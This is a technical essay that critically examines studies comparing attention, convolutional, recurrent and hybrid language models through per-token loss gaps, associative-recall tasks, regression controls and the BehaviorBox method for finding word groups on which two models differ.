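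Recall accounts for a much smaller share of the gap in the models outside the average. For the plain convolution, the share is between 40% and 44% at every size. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena model it is 40.3%, because attention was also well ahead on the other tokens, with a perplexity of 9.86 compared with 11.01. The 82% figure therefore applies to gated convolutions of up to about 360 million parameters, and the Hyena comparison is the only one above that size. Recall was still difficult for the large Hyena model, which had a perplexity of 3.43 on AR hits, compared with 2.41 for an attention model one-twentieth of its size.

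The share also depends on how the slice is defined. Adding any token on which attention does better raises the share, and a slice containing the whole text would account for 100% of the gap. The 82% is informative because AR hits are a small part of the text. The figure would also change with the kind of text, since repeated bigrams are more common in scientific papers and computer code than in books or encyclopedia articles.

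A share is also unstable when the total gap is small. Each configuration had only one training run, so the effect of the seed is unknown. If a different seed had raised RWKV's overall loss at 360 million parameters by 0.02 nats without affecting the AR hits, its share would have dropped from the cap to 82%. The share can be high even when the gap is negligible. A modified Hyena that splits its convolutions into four parallel groups came within 0.04 perplexity points of attention at 360 million parameters, but its published share was still 100%.

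### A recall task with several queries

The location of the gap does not explain why convolutions have trouble there. In earlier work, gated convolutions had solved an artificial recall task almost perfectly. In that task, the model reads a list of pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", then a single cue, "B", and must answer "3".

Arora and colleagues noticed that real text often requires several recalls in one passage, over different distances and with a large vocabulary. They designed *multi-query associative recall* (MQAR) to include these conditions, with many cues per sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, compared with at most about 50 in earlier versions.

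In two-layer models, attention solved every version of the task, with sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, using vectors of only 64 numbers (a *width* of 64). The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length.

In *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang attribute this difference to the convolution's fixed weights. Suppose a model must predict the second 7 and the second 3 in the sequence "A 3 B 7 B 7 A 3". The second B comes two tokens after the first, but the second A comes six tokens after the first. A convolution filter shifts every token by the same distances, so one filter cannot apply only the two-token shift for B and only the six-token shift for A. The model can apply different filters to different parts of its vectors, but a longer sequence has more possible distances and needs wider vectors to cover them. Attention finds the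 matching token by its content, so the distance doesn't matter.

This account fits the experiments. Arora and colleagues also prove that attention can solve the task with a width that does not depend on the sequence length. Every solution they know of for gated convolutions with a fixed number of layers needs more width as the sequence grows.

### Putting some attention back

Arora and colleagues also changed the architecture to see whether that would close the gap on real text. They started with BaseConv, a minimal gated convolution they designed, and replaced three of its layers with attention layers applied only at selected positions. The perplexities below are for models of about 360 million parameters.

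| Model | All tokens | AR hits | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| BaseConv with attention at random positions | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| BaseConv with attention at tokens that occurred earlier | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| BaseConv with attention at positions the model learns to select | 9.59 | 2.61 | 10.58 |
| BaseConv with attention at every position in three layers | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

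Adding attention at repeated tokens to BaseConv closed 94% of its overall perplexity gap with the transformer. For the smaller models it closed 97.4%, the figure in the paper's abstract. These results are stronger evidence than the share alone because they come from changing the supposed cause.

However, more than half of the improvement in loss came from tokens that are not AR hits, where perplexity fell from 11.52 to 10.50. This may be because the selection rule picks any token that has occurred before, including commas and "the", so it covers far more positions than the AR hits. Even before the change, AR hits accounted for only about half of BaseConv's gap at this size by the share formula. The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of attention at well-chosen positions is enough to match a transformer, but it does not isolate the effect of recalling rare bigrams.

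The random control at this size is also questionable. Attention at random positions made BaseConv considerably worse, mostly on tokens unrelated to recall, so something may have gone wrong in that run. The smaller models provide a better control. In those, placing attention at random positions lowered perplexity from 12.90 to 12.13, and placing it at repeated tokens lowered it to 11.06.

### Learning rates and the shape of the model

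A model can fail at a task because its architecture cannot represent a good solution or because training did not find one. For MQAR, Arora and colleagues tried four learning rates per architecture, from 0.0001 to 0.01, each about 4.6 times the previous one, and reported the best result.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, repeated these experiments with a finer search over learning rates, in a project of more than 3,000 training runs. Attention performed well over a wide range of rates. Hyena and Mamba, the state-space model from the previous section, scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow window, which can fall between two of the original four values. With the finer search, recurrent models generally improved, and Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width.

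A shared set of learning rates can therefore favour one architecture. The quality of the tuning then varies with the architecture and confounds the comparison. But sensitivity to the learning rate is partly a consequence of the architecture, so it can also be a mediator. Someone who can do only a few training runs would want the comparison to include the effect of this sensitivity, while someone asking what an architecture can do at its best would want it removed.

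The shape of the network can have a similar effect. Okpekpe and Orvieto also compared two Mamba models, each with 150 million parameters, on copying a string of tokens. The one with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 was correct 16% of the time, and the one with 12 layers and a width of 1,408 was correct 100% of the time. On MQAR, one-layer attention models failed at every width up to 2,048, while two-layer models succeeded at a width of 64. So even when two architectures have the same number of parameters, the choice of depth and width can determine which one scores higher.

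Adding a short convolution before the attention layer compares or combines tokens raised the one-layer model's accuracy from 2% to 99%. A difference between two named architectures may therefore come from a minor component that only one of them includes.

Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how easily they can be trained, not in what they can express. Their results support this better for Mamba than for Hyena. Even after careful tuning, one-layer Hyena needed a width greater than the sequence length, as Arora and colleagues' explanation predicts for fixed filters. Mamba did not need this width, but its weights depend on the input, which Arora and colleagues had identified as the remedy. Mamba was also not among the 17 models behind the 82% figure.

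The new experiments used only artificial tasks, so they do not change the gaps measured on The Pile. Most of the trained convolution models' shortfall there was on AR hits, whatever the reason. But it is now less certain how much of that shortfall a well-trained model of the same architecture would also have. Arora and colleagues took most settings for the models trained on The Pile from each architecture's own publications or code, and these were not necessarily the best settings for this data.

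One of their additional runs suggests that such settings matter on real text too. Changing a single Hyena hyperparameter from its default of 14 to 2 reduced the overall gap at 360 million parameters from 0.63 to 0.42 perplexity points. Perplexity on AR hits fell only from 3.83 to 3.46, still far above attention's 1.98. The hybrids don't establish how much of the gap comes from recall either, because adding attention may make a model easier to train as well as better at recalling earlier text.

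A firmer estimate would require tuning each architecture on The Pile itself and then training several seeds at the best settings. Better tuning would lower the share if it helped mainly on AR hits and raise it if it helped mainly on the other tokens.

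## Transformers and hybrid models compared token by token

Arora and colleagues added a few attention layers to a convolutional model, which made it perform almost as well as a transformer. Some later hybrid models outperform transformers. Li and Merrill compared Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B on English prose, Python, HTML and LaTeX to find out which tokens the hybrid predicts better. Their paired loss gap is the transformer's surprisal on a token minus the hybrid's, so a positive gap means that the hybrid did better.

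### What the hybrid replaces

A hybrid model has attention in some layers and recurrence in others. In Olmo Hybrid, three recurrent layers come before each attention layer. As Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, explain, the recurrent layers use a design called Gated DeltaNet, in which each unit keeps a matrix $S_t$ as its memory and updates it at every token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t.$$

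From its input at position $t$, the model computes the vectors $k_t$ (key), $v_t$ (value) and $q_t$ (query), along with two numbers between 0 and 1, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$. The last term of the update stores $v_t$ under the key $k_t$. The first term fades the old memory by the factor $\alpha_t$ and uses $\beta_t$ to change the content already stored under $k_t$. That content is erased at $\beta_t = 0.5$, and its sign is reversed as $\beta_t$ approaches 1. The output $y_t$ is what the memory returns for the query $q_t$.

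The sign reversal lets a layer swap two stored items. With $k_t = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta_t$ close to 1, the matrix in parentheses is close to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which exchanges two coordinates, much as the line `a, c = c, a` exchanges two variables in a program. Following a long series of such changes is called *state tracking*. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do it for series of any length, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. A recurrent layer has the opposite weakness, because its memory does not grow with the text. It holds about 0.55 million numbers per layer in Olmo Hybrid, compared with 268 million for a full attention layer after 32,000 tokens, so it cannot keep every item of a long list. Li and Merrill therefore expected the hybrid to gain most on tokens that depend on a changing state, and least on tokens that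 the model can copy.

According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), three of every four layers in the Olmo 3 transformer attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces exactly those layers with recurrent ones and keeps full attention in the remaining quarter, so the two models differ in whether they use recurrence or short-range attention in the replaced layers. *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), a summary from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a transformer as a model that can draw on every earlier token in every layer, which is not quite true of Olmo 3.

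### How closely the two models match

The two models share a tokenizer and most of their training recipe, but they differ in more than the replaced layers.

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Heads per layer | 32 | 30 |
| Pretraining data | Mix for the 7B model | Improved mix from Olmo 3 32B |
| Pretraining tokens | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
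| Learning rate | Cosine curve with a stretched second half | Standard cosine curve |
| Mid-training, on higher-quality data | 100 billion tokens | Two runs of 100 billion tokens on a filtered mix, with doubled batches, then merged |
| Long-context training | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Position signals in long-context training | Rescaled (YaRN) | Removed (DroPE) |

Li and Merrill scored the final released models, so all of these differences may contribute to the gap. The difference in pretraining data is the most worrying, because an improved mix could teach a model more facts and names. That would lower its loss mainly on content words, where the hybrid had its largest advantage. Merrill and colleagues began an early run on the older mix and saw similar trends in their evaluations, but only near the start of training.

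The treatment of position signals also affects performance at the text length used in this study. On RULER, a benchmark for long texts, Olmo 3 scores 89.3 at about 8,000 tokens. Olmo Hybrid scores 91.3 with rescaled signals and 89.8 without them, so its lead over Olmo 3 shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.5.

There is also no estimate of the seed's effect. Merrill and colleagues describe a single pretraining run for the hybrid, and the comparison uses a single Olmo 3 model. The two mid-training runs are not independent repeats, because both start from the same pretrained model and the developers merged them. At the end of pretraining, the average loss was 2.17 nats for the transformer and 2.14 for the hybrid, and it is unknown whether a second pair of runs would also differ by 0.03 nats.

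Better evidence that architecture is responsible comes from smaller models, which Merrill and colleagues trained on identical data at seven sizes up to about a billion parameters. The hybrid's loss was lower than the transformer's for a given amount of computing. They summarized each architecture's losses with the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and a lower $B$ means the model gets more from each token. With all five constants free, the uncertainty was too large to separate the architectures, as Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) acknowledges, although the same announcement says that the gains appear to be a property of the architecture. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. Those intervals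 are probably too narrow. They come from resampling 35 measurements per architecture, but each architecture had only seven training runs, each measured five times.

### The regression, term by term

Li and Merrill cut the texts into sequences of 8,192 tokens, scored every position with both models, and labelled each token. For prose they used parts of speech, and for code and markup they used categories such as identifier, comment and attribute. They first averaged the gap within each label. For prose, they then fitted a regression, which in the notation of the earlier sections is

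$$\Delta_i = a_{\text{domain}} + b_{\text{tag}} + c_{\text{piece}} + \beta_1 r_i + \beta_2 \bar\ell_i + \beta_3 \bar\ell_i^{\,2} + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k C_{k,i} + \beta_4 \log d_i + \beta_5 \log f_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a_{\text{domain}}$ | A separate starting level for each source of prose, such as news or Wikipedia |
| $b_{\text{tag}}$ | The effect of the token's label, which is the result of interest |
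| $c_{\text{piece}}$ | Whether the token is a whole word or the first, a middle or the last piece of one |
| $r_i$ | How far into the sequence the token is |
| $\bar\ell_i$ and $\bar\ell_i^{\,2}$ | The mean of the two models' losses on the token, as a measure of difficulty, and its square, which allows a curved relationship |
| $C_{k,i}$ | 1 if the token completes a sequence of $k$ tokens that already occurred in the text, otherwise 0 |
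| $d_i$ | The distance back to the last occurrence of the same token |
| $f_i$ | How often the token occurs in the sample |

They fitted this equation twice, once with detailed parts of speech as the label and once with three classes (content words, function words and "other"). The border between the classes is slightly uncertain because the main text counts particles and words like "which" as function words, while an appendix table puts both under "other".

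The equation has no term for individual documents, so it treats tokens from the same article as independent observations. As with the pseudoreplicated chicks in the first section, this makes the estimates look more certain than they are. The equation also has no interaction terms, so it assumes that frequency, for example, changes the gap equally for nouns and prepositions.

### Where the hybrid is ahead

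The hybrid had lower loss than the transformer on most kinds of token. In prose, its mean advantage was 0.0384 nats on content words and 0.0238 on function words, which means it gave the correct token about 3.9% more probability on content words and 2.4% more on function words. In code and markup, it did best on identifiers, strings, comments, ordinary text, attribute values and LaTeX commands.

Its advantage was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones in all seven domains, and the difference was largest in prose. An opening bracket starts something new, while a closing bracket completes something the text has already begun. The two look alike and are about equally common, so comparing them is better controlled than comparing nouns with prepositions.

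The advantage also shrank when a token completed a sequence that had occurred before. For example, after "a b c d a b", the token "c" completes a repeat of "a b c". Li and Merrill measured this for repeated sequences of 1 to 16 tokens and found that the advantage approached zero as the sequences grew longer.

Part of this decline could arise because long repeats are likely to produce many tokens that both models predict easily. If both models give the next token a probability above 0.97, both losses are below about 0.03 nats, so the gap between them must be too, whatever the architectures. A near-zero gap therefore shows that the hybrid gains little on long repeats, but it is weak evidence that the two models copy equally well.

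*Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (Sun and Iyyer, 2021) tested a hybrid that replaces attention in a transformer's first layer with a simple combination of the last 15 tokens. On passages whose final word requires long context to predict, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 32.5%. For words that had already appeared at least twice in the passage, it rose from 38.9% to 42.3%. This gain is compatible with the result for repeated sequences, since a word can recur without the sequence around it recurring, but it shows that replacing some attention can change how well a model predicts material that appeared earlier.

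### Raw and adjusted effects

The raw averages describe tokens as they occur in real text, while the adjusted effects compare tokens that are alike on the other measures. Li and Merrill express each adjusted effect relative to the overall mean, so a negative value means that the hybrid's advantage is below average, not that the transformer did better. If the overall mean gap were 0.03 nats and pronouns had an adjusted effect of −0.01, the hybrid would still be ahead by 0.02 nats on a pronoun that was average on the other measures.

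After adjustment, the hybrid's gain remained above the mean for content words and below it for function words. Gains varied more across individual function words, but they were among the smallest for auxiliary verbs, pronouns, words like "which" and the "to" of infinitives.

For repeated sequences, they extended the sum over $k$ to 16 and added the coefficients up to the length of the repeat, since a token that completes a repeated sequence of three also completes repeated sequences of two and one. For example, if the coefficients for lengths one, two and three were −0.010, −0.006 and −0.004, the effect of a three-token repeat would be −0.020. All the sums they report are negative, so repetition moved the gap toward the transformer even when the equation included difficulty. The sums are very uncertain for long sequences, which are rare and overlap heavily with slightly shorter ones.

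### The problem with the difficulty control

The measure of difficulty, $\bar\ell_i$, is the mean of the same two losses whose difference is the outcome. Write $T$ for the transformer's loss and $H$ for the hybrid's. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(T-H,\ \frac{T+H}{2}\right) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Cov}(T,H)-\operatorname{Cov}(H,T)-\operatorname{Var}(H)}{2} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)-\operatorname{Var}(H)}{2}.$$

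The covariance between the gap and difficulty is half the difference between the variances of the transformer's loss $T$ and the hybrid's loss $H$. The same holds in the full regression if $T$ and $H$ are replaced by their residuals after regressing each on the other predictors. The linear coefficient on difficulty is therefore positive when the transformer's residuals vary more than the hybrid's, and negative when they vary less.

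The transformer's losses might vary more for at least two reasons. The hybrid might reduce every loss by the same percentage, in which case it really does gain more on hard tokens. Or the transformer's predictions might contain more random error unrelated to how hard a token is. The coefficient is the same in both cases.

Even a small difference in spread between the two models' losses can matter. Suppose the standard deviations are 3.03 nats for the transformer and 3.00 for the hybrid, and the losses are almost perfectly correlated. The covariance is $(9.18 - 9.00)/2 = 0.09$, and dividing by a variance of about 9 gives a coefficient of 0.01. If content words are on average 2 nats harder than function words, the regression attributes 0.02 nats of the content words' advantage to difficulty, which is more than the raw difference of 0.0146 nats between the classes.

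This adjustment is correct if the hybrid reduces all losses by 1%. But if the transformer's extra spread is only random error, the adjustment would make two classes with equal expected gaps appear to differ by 0.02 nats in favour of function words. If the hybrid has the larger random error, the adjustment instead exaggerates its advantage on content words. The finding that the contrast survives adjustment is therefore more reliable if the transformer's losses are noisier. Publishing the two variances would help readers judge the adjustment, though it would not separate random error from a real relationship with difficulty.

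The overlap also has a more direct effect, which is negligible here. When the hybrid improves on a token, the mean loss falls by half the improvement. An improvement of 0.0146 nats therefore lowers the mean loss by about 0.007 nats, while the mean loss ranges over several nats.

The mean of the two losses is still a better measure of difficulty than one model's loss. The covariance of the gap with $T$ alone is $\operatorname{Var}(T)-\operatorname{Cov}(T,H)$, which is positive whenever the two losses have equal variances and are imperfectly correlated, even if neither model has an advantage on hard tokens. A third model would provide the best measure. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, would be convenient because it uses the same tokenizer, but it is also a transformer and may share some of Olmo 3's errors. Averaging its loss with that of a purely recurrent model would reduce that bias.

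Controlling for difficulty could remove part of the effect that Li and Merrill want to explain, even if difficulty were measured perfectly. Content words may be hard to predict because each position has so many candidates, and the hybrid may outperform the transformer on them for the same reason. Difficulty would then be a mediator between word type and the hybrid's advantage.

### How much the size of a word class limits the gain

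They propose that the number of candidates matters. The gap tends to be larger for parts of speech with more distinct tokens in the sample, although this relationship is much weaker after adjustment. To explain the relationship, they derive a limit on how much extra information about the earlier text can help once the class of the next token is known.

Let $V$ be the set of tokens in a class, such as all prepositions, and let $p^*$ be the true distribution over $V$ given the whole preceding text. Let $p_\phi$ be the best prediction from some limited summary $\phi$ of that text. The most that a richer summary could save is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p^*$ to $p_\phi$. A predictor that sees $\phi$ is free to ignore it and give every token in the class the same probability, $1/|V|$. The best predictor must do at least as well as this uniform one, $U$, so on average over texts

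$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p_\phi)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,U)\right] = \log|V| - \mathbb{E}\left[H(p^*)\right] \le \log|V|,$$

where $H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the true distribution, which cannot be negative. For a class of 10 tokens the limit is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. For a class of 20,000 it is 9.9 nats.

Li and Merrill state the limit for each individual text, but their proof supports it only for the average over texts. Suppose a class has two tokens, A and B, and 100 texts have the same summary. The next token is certain to be A in 99 of the texts and B in the other one. The best prediction from the summary gives B a probability of 0.01. In the exceptional text, a richer summary would save $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, which is above the stated limit of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The average saving over the 100 texts is 0.056 nats, which is within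 the limit.

The hybrid's advantage on function words is 0.0238 nats, about a hundredth of what the limit allows for even a 10-token class, so the limit cannot explain why the advantage is small. At most, the limit makes it plausible that larger classes leave more room for improvement.

It also leaves out part of the task, because a real model is not told the class of the next token. If every token belonged to exactly one class, its surprisal would be

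$$-\log p(x \mid \text{text}) = -\log p(\text{class} \mid \text{text}) - \log p(x \mid \text{class, text}),$$

and the limit would concern only the second term. The "there" of "there is" shows why this matters. Its class contains essentially one word, so once the class is known there is almost nothing left to predict, yet the hybrid's advantage on it is unusually large. That advantage must come mostly from predicting that such a construction is about to begin. Li and Merrill offer a similar explanation for this exception, suggesting that "there" often introduces something new into the discourse.

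### Three artificial tests

Labels like "noun" do not show what a model has to remember to predict a token, so Li and Merrill wrote simple test passages in which the answer depends on one earlier cue. They placed 32 to 1,024 tokens between the cue and the answer.

| Test | What the passage contains | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun memory | Two people of different genders and roles, then a reference to one role | Probability of the right pronoun against the wrong one | Hybrid better, usually in accuracy too |
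| Entity tracking | Two people of the same gender with different attributes, then a question about one attribute | Probability of the right name against the wrong one | Hybrid better, and above chance at every distance |
| Structural closure | An opened bracket or tag, then filler | Surprisal of the closing token | Transformer better at every distance |

All three tests require information from earlier in the passage, so distance alone cannot explain why the better model differs between tests. The third test is also scored differently. In the first two, the model only has to choose between two candidates that fit the same position. In the third, the score is the surprisal of a closing bracket, which also depends on the probability the model assigns to the bracketed passage ending there. Comparing the right closing token with a wrong one would remove this difference.

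On entity tracking, the transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances. A model that had forgotten the attributes would choose correctly about half the time, so one that does worse must systematically prefer the wrong name, perhaps because of the order of the names or the wording of the template. The result may therefore reflect a bias specific to these passages rather than a general weakness in memory.

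The first two tests are also a poor match for the theory behind hybrids. In state tracking, something changes repeatedly and the model has to apply the changes in order. Here each person has one role or attribute throughout, and the model could look up the answer, as in associative recall. Every cue is close enough for all of Olmo 3's attention layers to attend to it directly. The hybrid's better results reflect a real difference between the two models, but its theoretical advantage in state tracking does not predict them.

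### Filtered losses in smaller models

Li and Merrill then tested whether the pattern from the 7-billion-parameter pair would reappear in three models with about a billion parameters each: a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, all trained on matched data with the same budget. They scored several checkpoints of each model on all tokens and on two selected subsets.

The first set contained tokens from the ten parts of speech on which Olmo Hybrid had gained most, excluding any token that completed a repeated sequence of up to four tokens. The paper calls all ten open-class, but it lists only six families of content words, so at least four must come from elsewhere. The largest loss gap between the transformer and the hybrid at any checkpoint was about 0.12 nats on this set, compared with about 0.06 on all tokens. The hybrid had the lowest loss on this set, followed by the recurrent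 model and then the transformer.

The second set contained only tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence. On these tokens, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of both other models. On all tokens, its loss was about the same as the transformer's at later checkpoints, because its worse predictions on repeats offset its better predictions elsewhere. This deficit on repeats partly answers the earlier concern about easy tokens, since it shows that losses on repeated sequences can differ by several times the gap between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, at least between models of this size.

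This is the best evidence that the content-word pattern comes from the architecture, because the three models trained on the same data mixture and the selection was based on a different pair. But each architecture was trained only once, and the models may differ in parameter count. In Merrill and colleagues' study of smaller models, each architecture had the same layers, heads and width at a given size, and recurrent layers built that way have more parameters. At the 7-billion scale, substituting recurrent layers in this way raised the count from 6.8 to 7.7 billion until the developers removed two heads. If the billion-parameter models come from that study, as their learning-rate schedule suggests, the hybrid had a slight size advantage.

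Li and Merrill recommend filtered losses as a clearer signal for choosing between architectures. But if filtering doubles the variation between seeds as well as the gap between architectures, the signal is no clearer. Fehlauer and colleagues found that seeds disagree most on content words and rare words, which this filter tends to keep. Training two or three seeds of each small model would show whether filtering makes the architectures easier to tell apart.

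### The discourse-state hypothesis

The hybrid gains most over the transformer on content words outside repeated sequences. Li and Merrill suggest that this is because it better tracks the *discourse state*, meaning who and what a text has mentioned and how they are now related. Their example begins "John took the book and gave it to Mary. Mary grabbed her". A model that has tracked the book to Mary should assign a higher probability to "reading glasses" as the next words. They present this as a hypothesis, and they did not measure the discourse state of real texts or whether a given token depends on it. A token's word class is not enough to tell, because a noun can depend on the discourse state in one sentence and be nearly a copy of earlier text in another.

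Merrill and colleagues found that a hybrid built with Mamba-2 layers, which cannot perform the hardest forms of state tracking, did worse than the transformer at a billion parameters, while the Gated DeltaNet hybrid did better. This fits the hypothesis. But they also trained Gated DeltaNet hybrids without the sign reversal that lets a layer swap two items. Accuracy on an artificial state-tracking task with 128 updates fell from nearly perfect to 36%, while the loss on ordinary text improved with scale almost exactly as before.

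The hybrid's advantage in predicting ordinary text therefore probably does not come from its ability to follow swaps. Tracking a discourse may require a less demanding ability that the weaker version still has. The advantage could also come from easier training, since sudden spikes in gradient size became more frequent in Olmo 3 as training went on but stayed rare in Olmo Hybrid. Scoring the version without sign reversal on the filtered tokens would show whether the gain on content words depends on sign reversal. A direct test of the hypothesis would also need texts labeled with each change in what a character has, knows or is doing. Researchers could then compare equally common words that do and do not depend on such a change.

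## Finding the distinguishing features automatically

Li and Merrill chose their token labels, such as noun or closing bracket, before they measured anything. This can miss differences in text that nobody thought to label, such as the spelling "to-morrow" in old novels. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) presents a method that searches for such differences. Given two models and a large body of text, it returns groups of words on which one model does better and briefly describes each group in English.

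### From words to groups

BehaviorBox works with words because different model families split text into different tokens. A word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18.

Each word also gets a *contextual embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that represents the word and its surroundings. Words used in similar ways have similar lists. The embeddings come from Longformer, a separate language model for long documents. Tjuatja and Neubig then append the probabilities from the two models under comparison:

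$$x_w = (e_w,\ p_{w,1},\ p_{w,2}).$$

They call this list of 770 numbers a *performance-aware* embedding. Two words are close together if they have similar contexts and each of the two models predicts both words about equally well.

The next step uses a *sparse autoencoder*. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input from an intermediate representation. In a sparse one, nearly all the numbers in that representation are zero, so the network must rebuild each input from a few parts:

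$$f(x) = \text{BatchTopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and BatchTopK keeps only the largest values. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Here $f(x)$ has 3,000 numbers, called features, of which about 50 are active for an average word. For an exclamation mark in a fictional quarrel, one active feature might represent exclamation marks, another might represent dialogue, and a third might indicate that only the second model gave the mark a high probability.

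Two probabilities would have little influence among 768 other numbers, so Tjuatja and Neubig increased their scale until they made up 70% of the input's total magnitude. In trials on a smaller corpus, a higher weight meant that the same model did better more consistently within each group, but the groups were less coherent in meaning. At 90%, three in five features never became active.

For each feature, they grouped the words that activated it most strongly, up to 50, and dropped the weakest members. They kept the group if the median difference was more than 0.1 in probability or more than 1 nat in log-probability. The second threshold is for improbable words, since probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by only 0.009 but their logarithms differ by 2.3 nats. The autoencoder gets the raw probabilities, so it may fail to form groups of such words.

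Finally, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet received up to 20 words from each group in context, judged whether they belonged together, and wrote a description. In a second request, the model checked the description against the examples. Tjuatja and Neubig then corrected or discarded descriptions by hand and removed words that did not fit.

### Why this is still a method from outside

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on the activations of the model they want to understand, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). BehaviorBox needs only output probabilities from the models it compares. Its features describe kinds of text and how well each model predicts them, so a feature for archaic spelling is not evidence that either model contains a corresponding part.

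Longformer's embedding of a word also depends on the text after it, which the compared models did not have when they predicted the word. For example, one group consists of commas before "and". The models may really differ on those commas, but neither could have used the "and" to predict them.

### Size, post-training and family

Tjuatja and Neubig compared models from two families, Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, on about 80 million words from Dolma, an open collection of web pages, code, papers, books and encyclopedia articles. The table counts the groups in their published lists, including near-duplicates.

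| First model | Second model | Perplexity per word | Groups favouring the first | Groups favouring the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | 9.86 and 8.77 | 5 | 8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | 9.80 and 8.76 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 9.86 and 13.91 | 9 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B DPO | 9.80 and 12.76 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B | 9.86 and 9.80 | 29 | 16 |
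| Llama 2 13B | OLMo 2 13B | 8.77 and 8.76 | 19 | 17 |

The larger models did better on dialect and unusual spellings. In a group of casual and vernacular speech from literary text, Llama 2 13B gave the median word 0.197 more probability than the 7B model. The median gap in log probability was 1.78 nats, a probability ratio of about 5.9, and the larger model gave a higher probability to 75% of the words.

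The Chat and DPO models have had *post-training*, further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, yet the chat model does better on most of the groups in the Llama comparison. One of these groups contains the word "were" after "if you", and the chat model gave "were" a median of 0.14 more probability there.

The largest gaps between model families include "morrow" in "to-morrow". Llama 2 13B's probability for it was higher than OLMo 2 13B's by a median of 0.756, a ratio of about 12, and was higher for every word in the group.

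The number of groups is a poor guide to the size of a difference. Each group has at most 50 words, so 45 groups contain at most 2,250 of the 80 million words. The chat model can therefore do better on most of the groups and still do worse on the text as a whole. Unlike the repeated word pairs in Arora and colleagues' study, these groups are far too small to account for much of an average gap.

Tjuatja and Neubig emphasize that the two families have nearly equal perplexity, yet the most groups separate them. Tokenizers may be part of the reason, since 24 of the 45 groups that separate the 7B models have descriptions that mention tabs or other whitespace, which tokenizers handle differently. When one token covers parts of two words, the pipeline has to split the token's log-probability between them.

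Suppose a sentence ends with a period and a quotation mark. Model A treats both as one token and gives it a probability of 0.5, while model B gives the period 0.5 and then the quotation mark 1.0. Both models give the pair a probability of 0.5. But if the pipeline splits A's log-probability evenly, each mark gets 0.71, so A seems better at periods and B at quotation marks. Comparisons within a model family avoid this problem because the models share a tokenizer.

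### Groups selected for the gap they show

Tjuatja and Neubig took the groups from the same words they had trained the autoencoder on, and they report no test of the groups on other text. They set some text aside during training, but only to find and restart inactive features.

This matters because the autoencoder's input includes the two models' probabilities. If about 50 of 3,000 features are active per word, the average feature is active on about 1.3 million of the 80 million words, and the group contains only the top 50 of those words. A feature that responds to a high probability from one model and a low one from the other will, by construction, have a large gap between the two probabilities on those 50 words.

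Random variation could produce the same result. Suppose two equally good models differ by chance on a million words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The 50 words with the largest gaps in one direction would all have gaps above 1.9 nats. They would pass the threshold with perfect consistency, although the average gap across all the words is zero. BehaviorBox selects on the embedding as well as the gap, but the published medians are probably still too high for the kinds of text they describe.

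For a fair test on new text, researchers have to decide which words belong to a group from their context alone, and only then look up the probabilities. Running the same autoencoder on the new text would not be enough, because it would again use the probabilities to choose the words.

Tjuatja and Neubig ran one test on new text, in which they generated 500 texts each from Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B without a prompt and counted eight strings taken from the groups. Six were significantly more common in the output of the expected model, including tabs and "https" for Llama and commas for OLMo. The string "morrow" did not occur in these texts, but in a sample of 5,000 texts it appeared 20 times from Llama and never from OLMo.

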